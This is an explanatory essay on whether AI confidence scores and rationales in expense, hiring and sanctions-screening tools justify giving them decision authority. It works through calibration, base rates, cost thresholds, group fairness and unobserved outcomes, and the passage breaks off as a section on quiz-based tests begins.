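# Stated confidence and rationales as grounds for trusting AI recommendations in personnel and compliance decisions

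## What the system says about itself, and what is being decided

Employers and compliance departments use artificial intelligence (AI) to make recommendations about people, such as whom to shortlist or promote, whose expenses to query, and which customers to stop because their name resembles one on a sanctions list. Many of these systems also provide information such as a confidence figure, a few sentences of reasons, references to the relevant rules, or a dashboard showing all of these. The person who has to act often has little else to go on. If this information is good evidence that the recommendation is right, an organisation can sensibly let the system decide more, but otherwise it would be giving the system authority because of how its recommendations are presented.

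In an invented case, an employee returns from a three-day sales trip and submits a hotel bill, a restaurant receipt and two taxi fares. The company's expense tool marks the file "likely violation, 94% confident" and gives three reasons: the dinner cost more per head than the limit, the restaurant receipt is dated after the trip ended, and the two taxi fares are identical. It cites two sections of the travel policy, one on meals and one on duplicate claims. An analyst in the finance team sees all this on one screen, above buttons to approve or investigate. All three reasons fit the paperwork, but the flag would still be wrong if the employee had two clients at the table and forgot to list them, stayed an extra day with the manager's agreement, and took the same fixed-fare taxi twice.

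Real products contain most of these parts. Ramp, an American company that sells expense-management software, has a "policy agent" that explains its outcomes and links to the relevant section of the customer's policy. The agent sorts expenses into approve, reject and needs review. Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust* says it doesn't give a confidence percentage because the company's engineers regard such a figure as little better than a guess. The British government has a simpler tool, a dashboard that lists employees by name, with a score and the policy rules they have broken. The Department for Business and Trade's *DBT Expenses Fraud Detector*, an official record from February 2025, describes it. Fewer than 30 percent of travel buyers in a trade survey said they used AI for expense auditing and fraud detection, according to Business Travel News' *AI Auditing Fraud Detection Tops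 Satisfaction Levels*.

### What personnel and compliance decisions share

A confidence figure means something different in personnel decisions (shortlisting, promotion, dismissal) than in compliance decisions (fraud flags, misconduct findings, sanctions screening). A compliance decision usually depends on a fact about the past, such as whether a dinner broke the expenses policy. A hiring decision is a forecast about work that nobody has done yet, so there is no fact to check the recommendation against when the decision is made.

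Personnel and compliance decisions belong together because mistakes in both mainly harm the person being assessed and are rarely discovered. A false flag takes up an analyst's afternoon, but the employee may be investigated, have to repay money or lose their reputation. An applicant whom a screening tool ranks too low loses the chance of a job and may never learn why. Errors can also affect some people more than others. The Department for Business and Trade lists false positives among its tool's risks, especially for staff who claim more than average because they travel a lot.

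Organisations often never learn whether a recommendation was right. A firm can see how the people it hired perform, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. Fraud that a tool misses may never be detected. Human review is not always reliable either. Ramp reports that finance teams are often lenient and approve reasonable expenses that fall partly outside the policy, so its own staff built sets of carefully reviewed cases instead of treating customers' approvals as correct. The British department preferred plain rules to a statistical model partly because it had very little labelled data, meaning past claims already established as fraudulent or honest. An expense tool can attach a 94% confidence figure to thousands of files without anyone ever collecting the outcomes, whereas a weather forecaster who announces a 94% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained.

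### Four kinds of number

Products use the word "confidence" for quantities that have little to do with each other.

The oldest form of stated confidence is the score from a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, typically by computing a number for each case and comparing it with a cut-off. The number may rank cases well without being a probability of anything. In the British expense tool, each rule yields a 1 or a 0, and the department was considering heavier weights for more serious breaches; the resulting score is not a probability of fraud. Sanctions screening uses a similar number. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) provides a public search tool that scores how closely two names match in sound and in characters, with 100 for an exact match. Users set a minimum score, which OFAC calls a "confidence rating", but a customer who shares a common name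 with a listed person can score 100 and be somebody else. OFAC (2014) declines to recommend a threshold and tells users to choose one based on their own risk assessments.

Some scores give the probability that a human reviewer will make a particular decision, not that the decision is correct. ComplyAdvantage's *How the Search Algorithm Works*, the documentation of a commercial screening product, defines the match score as the predicted probability that a compliance analyst would escalate the profile as a true positive. An exact match on "Muhammad Ali" scores only 34, because the name is common. A matching country raises the score to 67, and a matching year of birth to 95. If analysts escalate too readily, the score can predict their behaviour perfectly and still overstate the chance that the customer is the sanctioned person.

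A different number comes from inside a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) defines a "token score" as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. For the expense file, this could be the probability of the word "violation" given the receipts, the policy and the instructions. The score measures how likely the model is to produce that wording at that point, which, as Kim and Kang point out, need not be the probability that the answer is correct.

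The same model can also be instructed to include a confidence figure in its reply. This is stated confidence, a number or phrase in which a system reports how likely its own output is to be right. The model generates the characters "94%" by the same process as the sentence around them. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), whose company develops an alternative to language models, write in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that "the answer is more text". Experiments are needed to establish what computation produces that text. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) sets out two possibilities: the figure may restate the token probabilities, or it may draw on a richer evaluation of the answer's quality.

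A vendor's published accuracy summarises results over some set of cases, so it stays the same whichever employee the tool is assessing. Ramp's announcement of its agents, reproduced in TechIntelPro's *Ramp Introduces AI Agents for Finance Automation* (2025), cited early users who reported 99% accuracy in approvals. To interpret that figure, a buyer would need to know who decided which approvals were correct and how hard the cases were. Accuracy can also depend on the data the customer supplies. Enigma's *OFAC Watchlist Screens*, the documentation of another screening service, gives a true positive rate of 99.97% on its test set, with a false positive rate of 0.4% when the customer supplies birth dates and 5% when it does not. Among 1,000 people who are not on the list, that is about 4 false alarms with birth dates and about 50 without. The same documentation includes a "match_confidence"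 for each person, which in its sample output is 1.0 for a "Joe Smith" who matches the first and last name on a list entry that has no birth date.

The 94% on the expense file might mean that the file scored 94 out of 100 on some scale of suspicion, that the model gave the word "violation" a probability of 0.94, that the model wrote "94%" when the prompt asked for a number, or that the tool got 94% of a test set right. The analyst will probably take it to mean something else, that about 94 in 100 of the files the tool marks 94% are violations. That reading assumes the number is calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy, and none of the four numbers is automatically calibrated.

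### Reasons, citations and dashboards

A rationale is the set of reasons a system gives for its recommendation. In the British rules-based tool, the rationale is the list of broken rules, which is also the computation that produced the score. A language model's rationale is further generated text, and its connection to whatever produced the flag has to be established. *AI expense review troubleshooting*, a help page from Pleo, another expense-software company, lists among the causes of incorrect flags an explanation that mentions a rule, such as an amount, that isn't in the customer's guidelines.

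A citation points to a source, such as a section of the travel policy, so a reader can check whether the passage exists and applies. A dashboard shows scores, flags and charts for many cases on one screen, and its layout determines which facts a reviewer sees first.

### A ladder of authority

How good this evidence must be depends on what the organisation lets the output do. Researchers have graded automation for decades, a practice that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who can only monitor. For recommendations about people, it is more useful to grade organisational authority, meaning the weight a recommendation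 carries in the decision.

| Rung | What the output does | The expense file |
|---|---|---|
| Background information | Sits alongside other material; nobody has to respond | The flag appears in a monthly summary of spending |
| Ordering a queue | Determines which cases a person opens first | The file moves to the top of the analyst's list |
| Reviewed recommendation | Proposes an outcome; a person examines the case and decides | The analyst reads the receipts, then approves or investigates |
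| Decision by default | Takes effect unless a person intervenes | The tool rejects the claim after five days unless the analyst objects |
| Decision without review | Takes effect at once | The tool rejects the claim and opens a misconduct case |

The second rung gives the tool more power than it seems to. If the tool ranks two hundred files and the analyst has time for fifty, the ranking determines which hundred and fifty go unreviewed. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, observe something similar in hiring, where recruiters may keep formal authority while the screening system influences which applications get attention and how candidates come across before anyone reads their applications. They also distinguish interpreting evidence from changing a rule. Recognising that an unusual qualification meets a requirement is assessment, but waiving the requirement takes authority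 that an organisation may reserve for a senior administrator. The ladder concerns authority over cases, whereas a tool that excused the expensive dinner because clients were present, under a policy with no such exception, would be rewriting the policy.

An organisation may be wrong about how automated its own system is. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, treats a decision as in effect automated if the person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the briefing advises organisations to presume automation and design their oversight accordingly. It also advises that systems supply confidence scores and a clear rationale so that operators can judge the output, which makes the safeguard depend on the quality of those scores and rationales.

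Stated confidence can also determine whether a person reviews a decision. Ramp lets customers choose how much the agent does alone. One setting sends every expense above $50 to a person. Another, which Ramp often uses itself, sends an expense to a person only when the agent finds it suspect. Under the second setting, if the agent mistakenly approves an expense it treats as clear-cut, no one who could correct the mistake sees it.

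Commercial pressure favors giving these tools more autonomy. AppZen's *The expense audit tool you choose will define your finance team's future*, a vendor's sales guide, argues that a tool which flags a violation for a human reviewer has merely redistributed the work. The argument has some merit, since a reviewer who must redo every case saves no time. But a tool's ability to act alone does not settle whether it should be permitted to. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice that developers can make independently of the system's capability, and in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) an assessment of capability informs the permitted level of autonomy but does not determine it.

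### Being trusted and deserving trust

Ramp describes a gradual promotion, from suggestions to action on some expenses to full autonomy, as customers see the agent getting things right and grow comfortable with it. Whether the agent deserves that comfort depends on the agent, not on how customers feel. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) bases its account on this distinction. A system is trustworthy for a specific task if it can do that task, and trust in it is warranted only if the trustworthiness causes the trust. The paper gives the example of a polished interface. Well-funded developers tend to produce both better interfaces and better models, so the two often occur together. A user who trusts the model because of the interface would go on trusting it if the model got worse, so that trust is unwarranted even if the model is good.

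The definition suggests an experiment that measures how much people trust a system, changes how good the system is, and then measures their trust again. In the expense case, the company could switch to a less accurate tool without telling the analysts, as long as the new tool gave equally fluent reasons and equally high percentages. If the analysts accepted its flags just as often, they were basing their acceptance on something other than accuracy. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) presents the same causal criterion as the standard one in automation research.

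Popularity is no substitute for such a test. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on trust and audit, the philosopher Onora O'Neill mocked an advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. They can be, and anyone deciding whom to trust needs evidence of honesty, competence and reliability. The travel buyers in the trade survey who used AI auditing rated its effectiveness at 4.07 out of 5, but that rating records their opinion of their tools. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, notes that users may misjudge how trustworthy a system is.

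Jacovi and colleagues describe two routes to warranted trust, which correspond fairly closely to the attachments on the expense file. People may trust a doctor for citing respectable studies or for having a long history of correct diagnoses. A rationale offers the first kind of support, but the user must understand the system's true reasoning and have grounds to consider it sound. An accuracy figure offers the second, but the test cases must resemble the ones the system will face. Stated confidence is harder to classify. It looks like a track record, but the system generates it anew for each file, and people have to compare it with outcomes before it can serve as one.

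A confidence figure or a rationale must at least depend on whether the recommendation is right before it is a reason to give a system more authority. If the tool would have attached the same 94% and three equally persuasive reasons to a mistaken flag, they give the analyst no reason to believe this one. That dependence must also hold across the whole class of files over which the system would gain authority, because moving from reviewed recommendations to decisions by default affects every later claim, including those from employees who forgot to record that they had taken two clients to dinner.

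## What a confidence figure would have to mean: calibration, base rates, costs and groups

The analyst's natural reading of "94% confident" holds only if the tool is calibrated. Formally, that means that at every confidence level v that the tool uses, a share v of its outputs turns out to be right:

P(output is right | stated confidence = v) = v

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that the language models they tested were overconfident on average, with an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%.

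The condition applies to a whole class of outputs. The employee in the invented case either broke the travel policy or did not, so the analyst cannot tell whether 94% was the right number by investigating that one file. That requires the record of all the files marked 94%.

### Ten files

Suppose the expense tool flags ten files and an auditor then establishes the truth about each of them.

| Stated confidence | Files | Real violations | Share right |
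|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right flag and 0 for a wrong one. A right flag at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. For the ten files:

Brier score = (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.225

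A perfect Brier score is zero. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting its true belief. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to grade language models for this reason. The penalty for mild exaggeration is small, though. If certain flags are right 80% of the time, a tool that gives them 80% confidence scores 0.16 on average, and one that gives them 90% scores 0.17.

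Expected calibration error looks at calibration alone. It sorts cases into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

Expected calibration error = 5/10 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 5/10 × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.15

The tool's figures are off by 15 percentage points on average. This average uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the figures are too high or too low. Michael and colleagues therefore also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Here it is 75% − 60%, or 15 points, the same as the average error because both confidence levels are too high.

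The result depends on how the flags are binned. Suppose a different tool raises five flags at 90% confidence and five at 70%, and four are right at each level. The error is 0.10 with a bin for each level but zero with a single bin, because average confidence and accuracy are then both 80%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten equal bins and caution that their figures are sensitive to this choice.

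Ten cases are also far too few to show whether a tool's stated confidence is accurate. Even if flags given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, a batch of five will contain at least one error about 41% of the time.

### Calibrated and useless

A rule that attached 60% to every flag would be perfectly calibrated on these files, because six of the ten flags are right, and its expected calibration error would be zero. But the analyst couldn't use it to decide which file to open first. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses the general form of this example, in which a predictor that always outputs the average outcome is calibrated. A buyer who compared products on expected calibration error alone would choose the 60% rule over the original tool, even though the tool puts four of the six real violations in its 90% pile.

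The constant rule lacks discrimination, the ability of a score to separate true cases from false ones. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen true case has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. The ten files contain 24 pairs of one violation and one honest file. The violation has the higher figure in 12 pairs, the same figure in 10 and the lower one in 2, so the AUC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71. The constant rule has an AUC of 0.5, the same as chance.

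The Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination. The constant rule scores 0.24, slightly worse than the overconfident tool's 0.225. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) splits the score into a calibration loss and a refinement loss, which reflects discrimination. On the ten files, the calibration loss is the average squared gap, (0.1² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.025. The remaining 0.20 is what the tool would score if someone relabelled its 90% as 80% and its 60% as 40%. Anyone with enough past outcomes can do this, and the AUC stays at 0.71 because the order of the files doesn't change. Poor calibration is therefore often easy to fix, while poor discrimination requires better information or a better model.

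A Brier score is also hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of cases in which the thing looked for is present. If 1% of files contain a violation, a program that outputs 1% for every file scores 0.0099 without identifying any violations. On multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing at random and stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875, the baseline that ffrench-Constant and colleagues use. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, point out that a classifier scoring 0.15 may be as good as the problem allows, or may be poor at a problem where near-perfect prediction is possible.

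### When violations are rare

Low base rates cause a more familiar problem. Suppose a company processes 10,000 expense files, 1% of which contain a violation. Its tool flags 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the honest files.

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, about 15%. This share is the positive predictive value. With base rate p, it is

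positive predictive value = p × detection rate / (p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

The tool sorts 9,495 of the 10,000 files correctly, so its vendor could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 99%.

The vendor of the same tool could truthfully state 95% confidence on each flag. Suppose it tested the tool on 5,000 files with violations and 5,000 without, a convenient way to get plenty of examples of both kinds. The tool would produce 4,500 true flags and 250 false ones, so 94.7% of its flags would be right. A confidence figure fitted to that collection is calibrated there but almost 80 points too high at a company where violations are rare, even though the detection and false-alarm rates are the same. At a company where 10% of files contain violations, about 67% of flags would be right. Calibration therefore depends on both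 the system and the population it is used on, and a customer whose files differ from the vendor's can't assume that the figure will hold.

Catching more violations barely raises the share of flags that are right, because the false flags come from the 9,900 files with no violation. The tool would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% for half its flags to be right while still catching 90% of violations, and about 0.1% for nine in ten to be right. Sanctions screening is harder still. If one person in 10,000 were on the list, Enigma's 5% false-alarm rate for searches without birth dates would produce about 500 false alarms for each true match.

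A tool can be worth using even if only 15% of its flags are correct. The finance team finds 90 of the 100 violations by reading 585 files instead of 10,000. Whether 15% is enough depends on what happens to a flagged employee.

### How high the probability has to be

Let p be the probability that a file contains a violation, F the cost of a false alarm (here, sanctioning an honest employee) and M the cost of a miss. Acting on the file costs (1 − p) × F on average, and leaving it alone costs p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to

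p > F / (F + M)

If a wrongful sanction is nine times worse than a miss, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5. In choosing whom to interview, a miss may be the worse error. A firm that considers overlooking a good applicant four times worse than wasting an hour on an unsuitable one should invite anyone with more than a 20% chance of being suitable.

*From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) derives a fuller version of the formula in which correct decisions also have costs, since a justified investigation still takes time. F is then how much more a false alarm costs than a correct clearance, and M is how much more a miss costs than a correct detection. Applied to atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes, the formula gives thresholds of 38%, 29% and 22% for assumed stroke probabilities of 2.5%, 3.7% and 5.5%.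 *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* includes a method for avoiding economically incoherent costs, such as those that make a wrong decision cost less than the right one whatever the facts.

The data don't determine the costs of errors, and reasonable people disagree widely about them. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that failing to identify a future reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as a false alarm. Put into the formula, those ratios give thresholds of about 28% and 6%. The costs may also fall on different people. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) observes that in lending, the lender bears most of the loss from a bad loan and the applicant bears most of the loss from a wrongful refusal. An employer that counts only its own losses will set too low a bar for sanctions,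 because the employee bears most of the harm from a wrongful one.

The formula assumes a choice between acting and doing nothing, but a company can usually have a person review the file. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) adds manual review at a fixed cost R. Leaving the file alone is then best when the probability of a violation is below R / M, acting automatically is best above 1 − R / F, and review is best in between. If F is still 9, M is still 1, and a review costs a tenth as much as a miss, including the cost of the reviewer's own mistakes, then review is best from 10% to about 99%. The option of review therefore raises the threshold for an automatic sanction from 90% to about 99%. The review band disappears only if a review costs at least 0.9 times as much as a miss. At these costs, a reviewer should check the flags that are right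 15% of the time, and the unflagged files, of which about 0.1% contain violations, can be left alone.

All these thresholds assume calibrated probabilities. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tests what happens without them. It measures cost in human reviews, so sending everything to a person costs 1.00 per item. A wrong automatic action costs 10, so the system should act only when its confidence is above 90%. On a Portuguese test set, a well-calibrated model called Jev reduced the cost to 0.248 with this theoretical threshold, close to the 0.234 from a threshold fitted to data. A multilingual version of another model, Laya, cost 0.99 with its uncorrected confidence figures and 0.79 after a standard correction that rescales every figure by one common factor.

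The correction failed where the stakes were highest. When a wrong action was counted as being as bad as a hundred reviews, which put the threshold at 99%, the loss per item for the English version of Laya rose from 0.83 before rescaling to 1.01 after it. A single correction for the whole range may not fix the extreme end, where there are few errors from which to fit a better one. This matters for sanctions because severe and irreversible measures are the ones that need thresholds of about 99%.

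Good average scores also don't show whether a confidence figure is useful for a particular decision. The Brier score combines performance at all possible thresholds, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* explains, while an organisation uses one or two. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) compares two constructed forecasters. Forecaster A gives 0% to a sixth of cases, 50% to two thirds and 100% to the remaining sixth. Forecaster B gives about 21% to half the cases and about 79% to the other half. If both are calibrated, they have identical Brier scores, but A is more useful for a decision with a threshold of 25%, and B for one with a threshold of 50%. At the 90% threshold for sanctions, A identifies a sixth of all cases with certainty, and B identifies none.

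### One figure for different groups

A confidence figure can also be right on average but wrong for an identifiable group. Suppose a system raises 1,000 flags, each with a stated confidence of 80%. Of the 750 flags on office staff, 90% (675) are right. Of the 250 on staff who travel constantly, 50% (125) are right. Overall, 800 of the 1,000 flags are right, which matches the stated 80%, but the travelling staff receive 125 of the 200 false flags despite receiving only a quarter of all flags.

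Perez-Lebel and colleagues give a starker medical example, in which a cancer-risk classifier gives a group of patients a calibrated 60% although everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of another does. They call the resulting error grouping loss. For the Brier score, it is the average squared difference between each case's true probability and the average true probability of all cases with the same stated figure. In the expense example, that is 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.03, out of a Brier score of 0.16. Calibration error is zero, so measuring expected calibration error would not reveal the problem. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in widely used image and language networks, notably when the test data differed from the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) reports substantial grouping loss in the confidence figures of large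 language models.

The obvious remedy is to check each group separately, but the results depend on how the groups are chosen. Splitting the travelling staff again by country, seniority or type of client could give a different figure each time. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that guarantees for single individuals are impossible in general. An 80% on one employee's file therefore always describes a class of files to which it belongs, and the employee may reasonably object to the choice of class.

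### Two kinds of equality that conflict

Even with the groups agreed, two natural demands conflict. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial instrument that rates criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to prove right for both groups. Chouldechova shows that both findings were correct, and that the first follows from the second whenever base rates differ enough. The argument rests on an identity that holds for any tool that sorts people into flagged and not flagged:

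false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the group's base rate and PPV is the positive predictive value. Suppose a company has two offices with 3,000 employees each, and its tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of violations | 20% | 40% |
| Employees with violations | 600 | 1,200 |
| Honest employees | 2,400 | 1,800 |
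| Violations caught (70%) | 420 | 840 |
| All flags (60% of them right) | 700 | 1,400 |
| Honest employees flagged | 280 | 560 |
| False-alarm rate | 11.7% | 31.1% |

The formula gives the same results: 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.7 = 0.117 for office A and 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.7 = 0.311 for office B. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both offices, but an honest employee in office B is 2.7 times as likely to be flagged as one in office A. Recorded reoffending rates also differed in the COMPAS data, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

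A designer can choose which equality to give up. Chouldechova calculates that equalising the COMPAS false-alarm rates while keeping predictive value equal would mean missing about 70% of the black defendants who reoffend. Letting predictive value differ slightly between the groups allows a much wider range of error rates, and she thinks this may be better in some cases.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for probability scores without any cut-off. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the property (violators, say), and the same average score in both groups for people who lack it. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

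The two offices show why. Let x be the average score of honest employees and y the average score of violators, the same in both offices. Calibration makes each office's average score equal its base rate, so

Office A: 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2

Office B: 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means that every honest employee scores 0% and every violator 100%. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem holds for any way of assigning scores, so a panel of human investigators faces the same conflict.

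Neither proof shows which equality matters more. For a tool that only orders an analyst's queue, there is a strong case for equal predictive value, since the analyst needs a flag to mean the same thing in both offices. Once a flag triggers a sanction, the false-alarm rate is harder to set aside, because it is an honest employee's risk of being flagged.

### Calibration within many subgroups

One influential reply is to strengthen calibration instead of giving it up for another criterion. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defends calibration with an artificial weather forecast. A year in advance, an algorithm gives a rain probability of 80% for each of ten days in city A and 20% for each of ten days in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The forecast was as good as anyone could ask, but it gave A's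 sunny days an 80% chance of rain and B's sunny days 20%, which violates the requirement of equal average scores. Because nobody could have told A's sunny days from its rainy ones in advance, the paper does not treat the difference as discrimination.

The analogy is persuasive about what a forecaster can know, but weaker about the consequences for the people concerned. A forecast of rain does no harm to a day that turns out sunny, whereas an honest employee in office B may face an investigation. An investigator can also often get more information, for instance by asking who was at the dinner, which brings prediction closer to perfect and eases the conflict.

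According to the same paper, calibration within a few large groups is too weak. A lender could give every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average repayment probability. The figure would be perfectly calibrated for that community, but the members who would have repaid would lose their chance of a loan. Multicalibration addresses this by requiring calibration within every subgroup in a large specified collection, such as all groups that a combination of four recorded attributes can define. The subgroups may overlap.

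Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that learns a multicalibrated predictor from labelled examples by repeatedly correcting its estimates for groups where they are inaccurate, as long as the groups aren't too small. It can also make an existing predictor multicalibrated without increasing its squared error. This is an advantage over remedies that equalise error rates, which may make predictions less accurate.

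However, multicalibration needs more data than ordinary calibration. Ordinary calibration takes on the order of 1/ε² labelled cases to bring the error down to ε. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that multicalibration takes on the order of 1/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors, when the list of groups can grow as the tolerated error shrinks. Halving the error then takes about eight times as many cases instead of four times as many. For a tolerated error of 0.05, the two expressions give 400 and 8,000, which show the rough scale but are not sample sizes to plan with. The 1/ε² rate still applies to a short, fixed list of groups. A department with very little labelled data, as the British one had, is unlikely to manage more than such a list.

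A vendor's predictor may be harder for a buyer to check than it was for the vendor to build. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, proves that estimating a given predictor's multicalibration error can be NP-hard, even approximately, for some rich collections of groups, so no known method is sure to finish in reasonable time on large problems. Faster methods give a rougher estimate, within a factor of about three for a predictor that uses ten confidence levels. A company that cares about a dozen named groups can avoid the difficulty by checking each one directly.

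Two limits would remain even with unlimited data and computing power. Groups must be identifiable from the recorded information, so the tool cannot protect employees who took clients to dinner and forgot to list them. Unequal false-alarm rates would also persist, because multicalibration includes calibration within each office and the impossibility results therefore fully apply. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also explicitly leave aside the case in which the training data are themselves biased.

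### Outcomes that nobody sees

Every calculation so far has used known outcomes, but organisations often lack these because their own decisions determine which outcomes they can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem*, which named this difficulty, uses the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem when they compared an algorithm with judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists hiring and financial auditing among the affected fields.

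Suppose a firm receives 1,000 applications and hires 100 people, of whom 70 do well. Anywhere from 7% to 97% of the applicants could have done the job, depending on how many of the 900 rejected applicants could have done it. Treating all 900 as failures gives the 7% figure, but that would be a mistake. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) stresses that an outcome nobody could have observed should count as missing.

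Suppose a screening tool selects 100 applicants from the same pool and rates each of them 80% likely to succeed. The firm had hired 40 of them, of whom 30 did well, and rejected the other 60. Because nobody knows how those 60 would have done, the tool's true success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, and the data can't show whether the 80% is calibrated or badly inflated. D'Amour describes the same gap in evidence from his work for a microlending company. When the model rejected someone the loan officers had approved, repayment records showed who was right, but when it recommended someone they had refused, no record existed. The uncertainty grows with the share of the model's recommendations that people had rejected, so a tool that promises to find overlooked talent is harder to check than one that recommends the same people as before.

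Estimating the missing outcomes from similar people whom the firm did hire can mislead, because recruiters see things that the records omit. Suppose a firm hires applicants with long career gaps only if they impress at interview, and nearly all of those hires do well. A model trained on records that include the gap but not the interview will rate applicants with career gaps as excellent prospects, and its 90% confidence figures will look calibrated when checked against everyone the firm hired. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when decision-makers use unrecorded information of this kind, the data can only narrow the answer to a range without further assumptions.

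Comparisons between groups have the same problem. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) shows that such data alone are not enough to calculate average error or group differences that depend on the true outcome. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) treats comparing only accepted people as the naive approach. A firm could find equal accuracy for the men and women it hired and still be rejecting a much larger share of capable women than of capable men.

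Compliance data have a similar gap. In the earlier example, a company that investigates only flagged files will find 90 true violations and 495 false alarms, and can calculate that 15% of its flags are right. It never sees the 10 violations the tool missed, so it can't know that the tool detects 90% of them. If it later trains a new version on its own records, those 10 files will be labelled as honest claims. Checking a random sample of unflagged files would recover some of the missing data.

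The outcomes an organisation does record may also measure the wrong thing. Zhao and Wei break the probability of a recorded hiring outcome into three parts: whether anyone sees the application, whether the recruiter then takes the next step, and whether the outcome follows. If half of similar applications are read, a fifth of those lead to an interview and half of the interviews lead to an offer, 5% is a perfectly calibrated probability of an offer. But it is very weak evidence of whether the applicant could do the job. ComplyAdvantage's match score has the same limitation because it forecasts what analysts will do. For criminal risk tools, the recorded outcome is a new arrest. Chouldechova points out that American police clear only about 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, so some defendants recorded as not reoffending probably did.

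When the error in the recorded outcome is systematic, better data can make a tool worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two people with the same arrest record, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. The same person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest and worsens its predictions of crime. The paper shows this using real arrest records but simulated offences, because undetected crimes are not recorded.

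Expense data can produce the same reversal. Suppose two employees have one past finding each, but one works in an office that audits every claim and the other in an office that audits one claim in ten. The first has probably broken the policy less often, but is more likely to have another finding next year. A tool that predicts findings can be perfectly calibrated and still rank the two in the wrong order.

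## Tests of whether models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

Most of the evidence on language models' stated confidence comes from quizzes, which avoid the problem of unseen outcomes because the researcher knows every answer in advance. The model answers each question and states how likely it is to be right, and the researcher compares these estimates with the model's actual accuracy.

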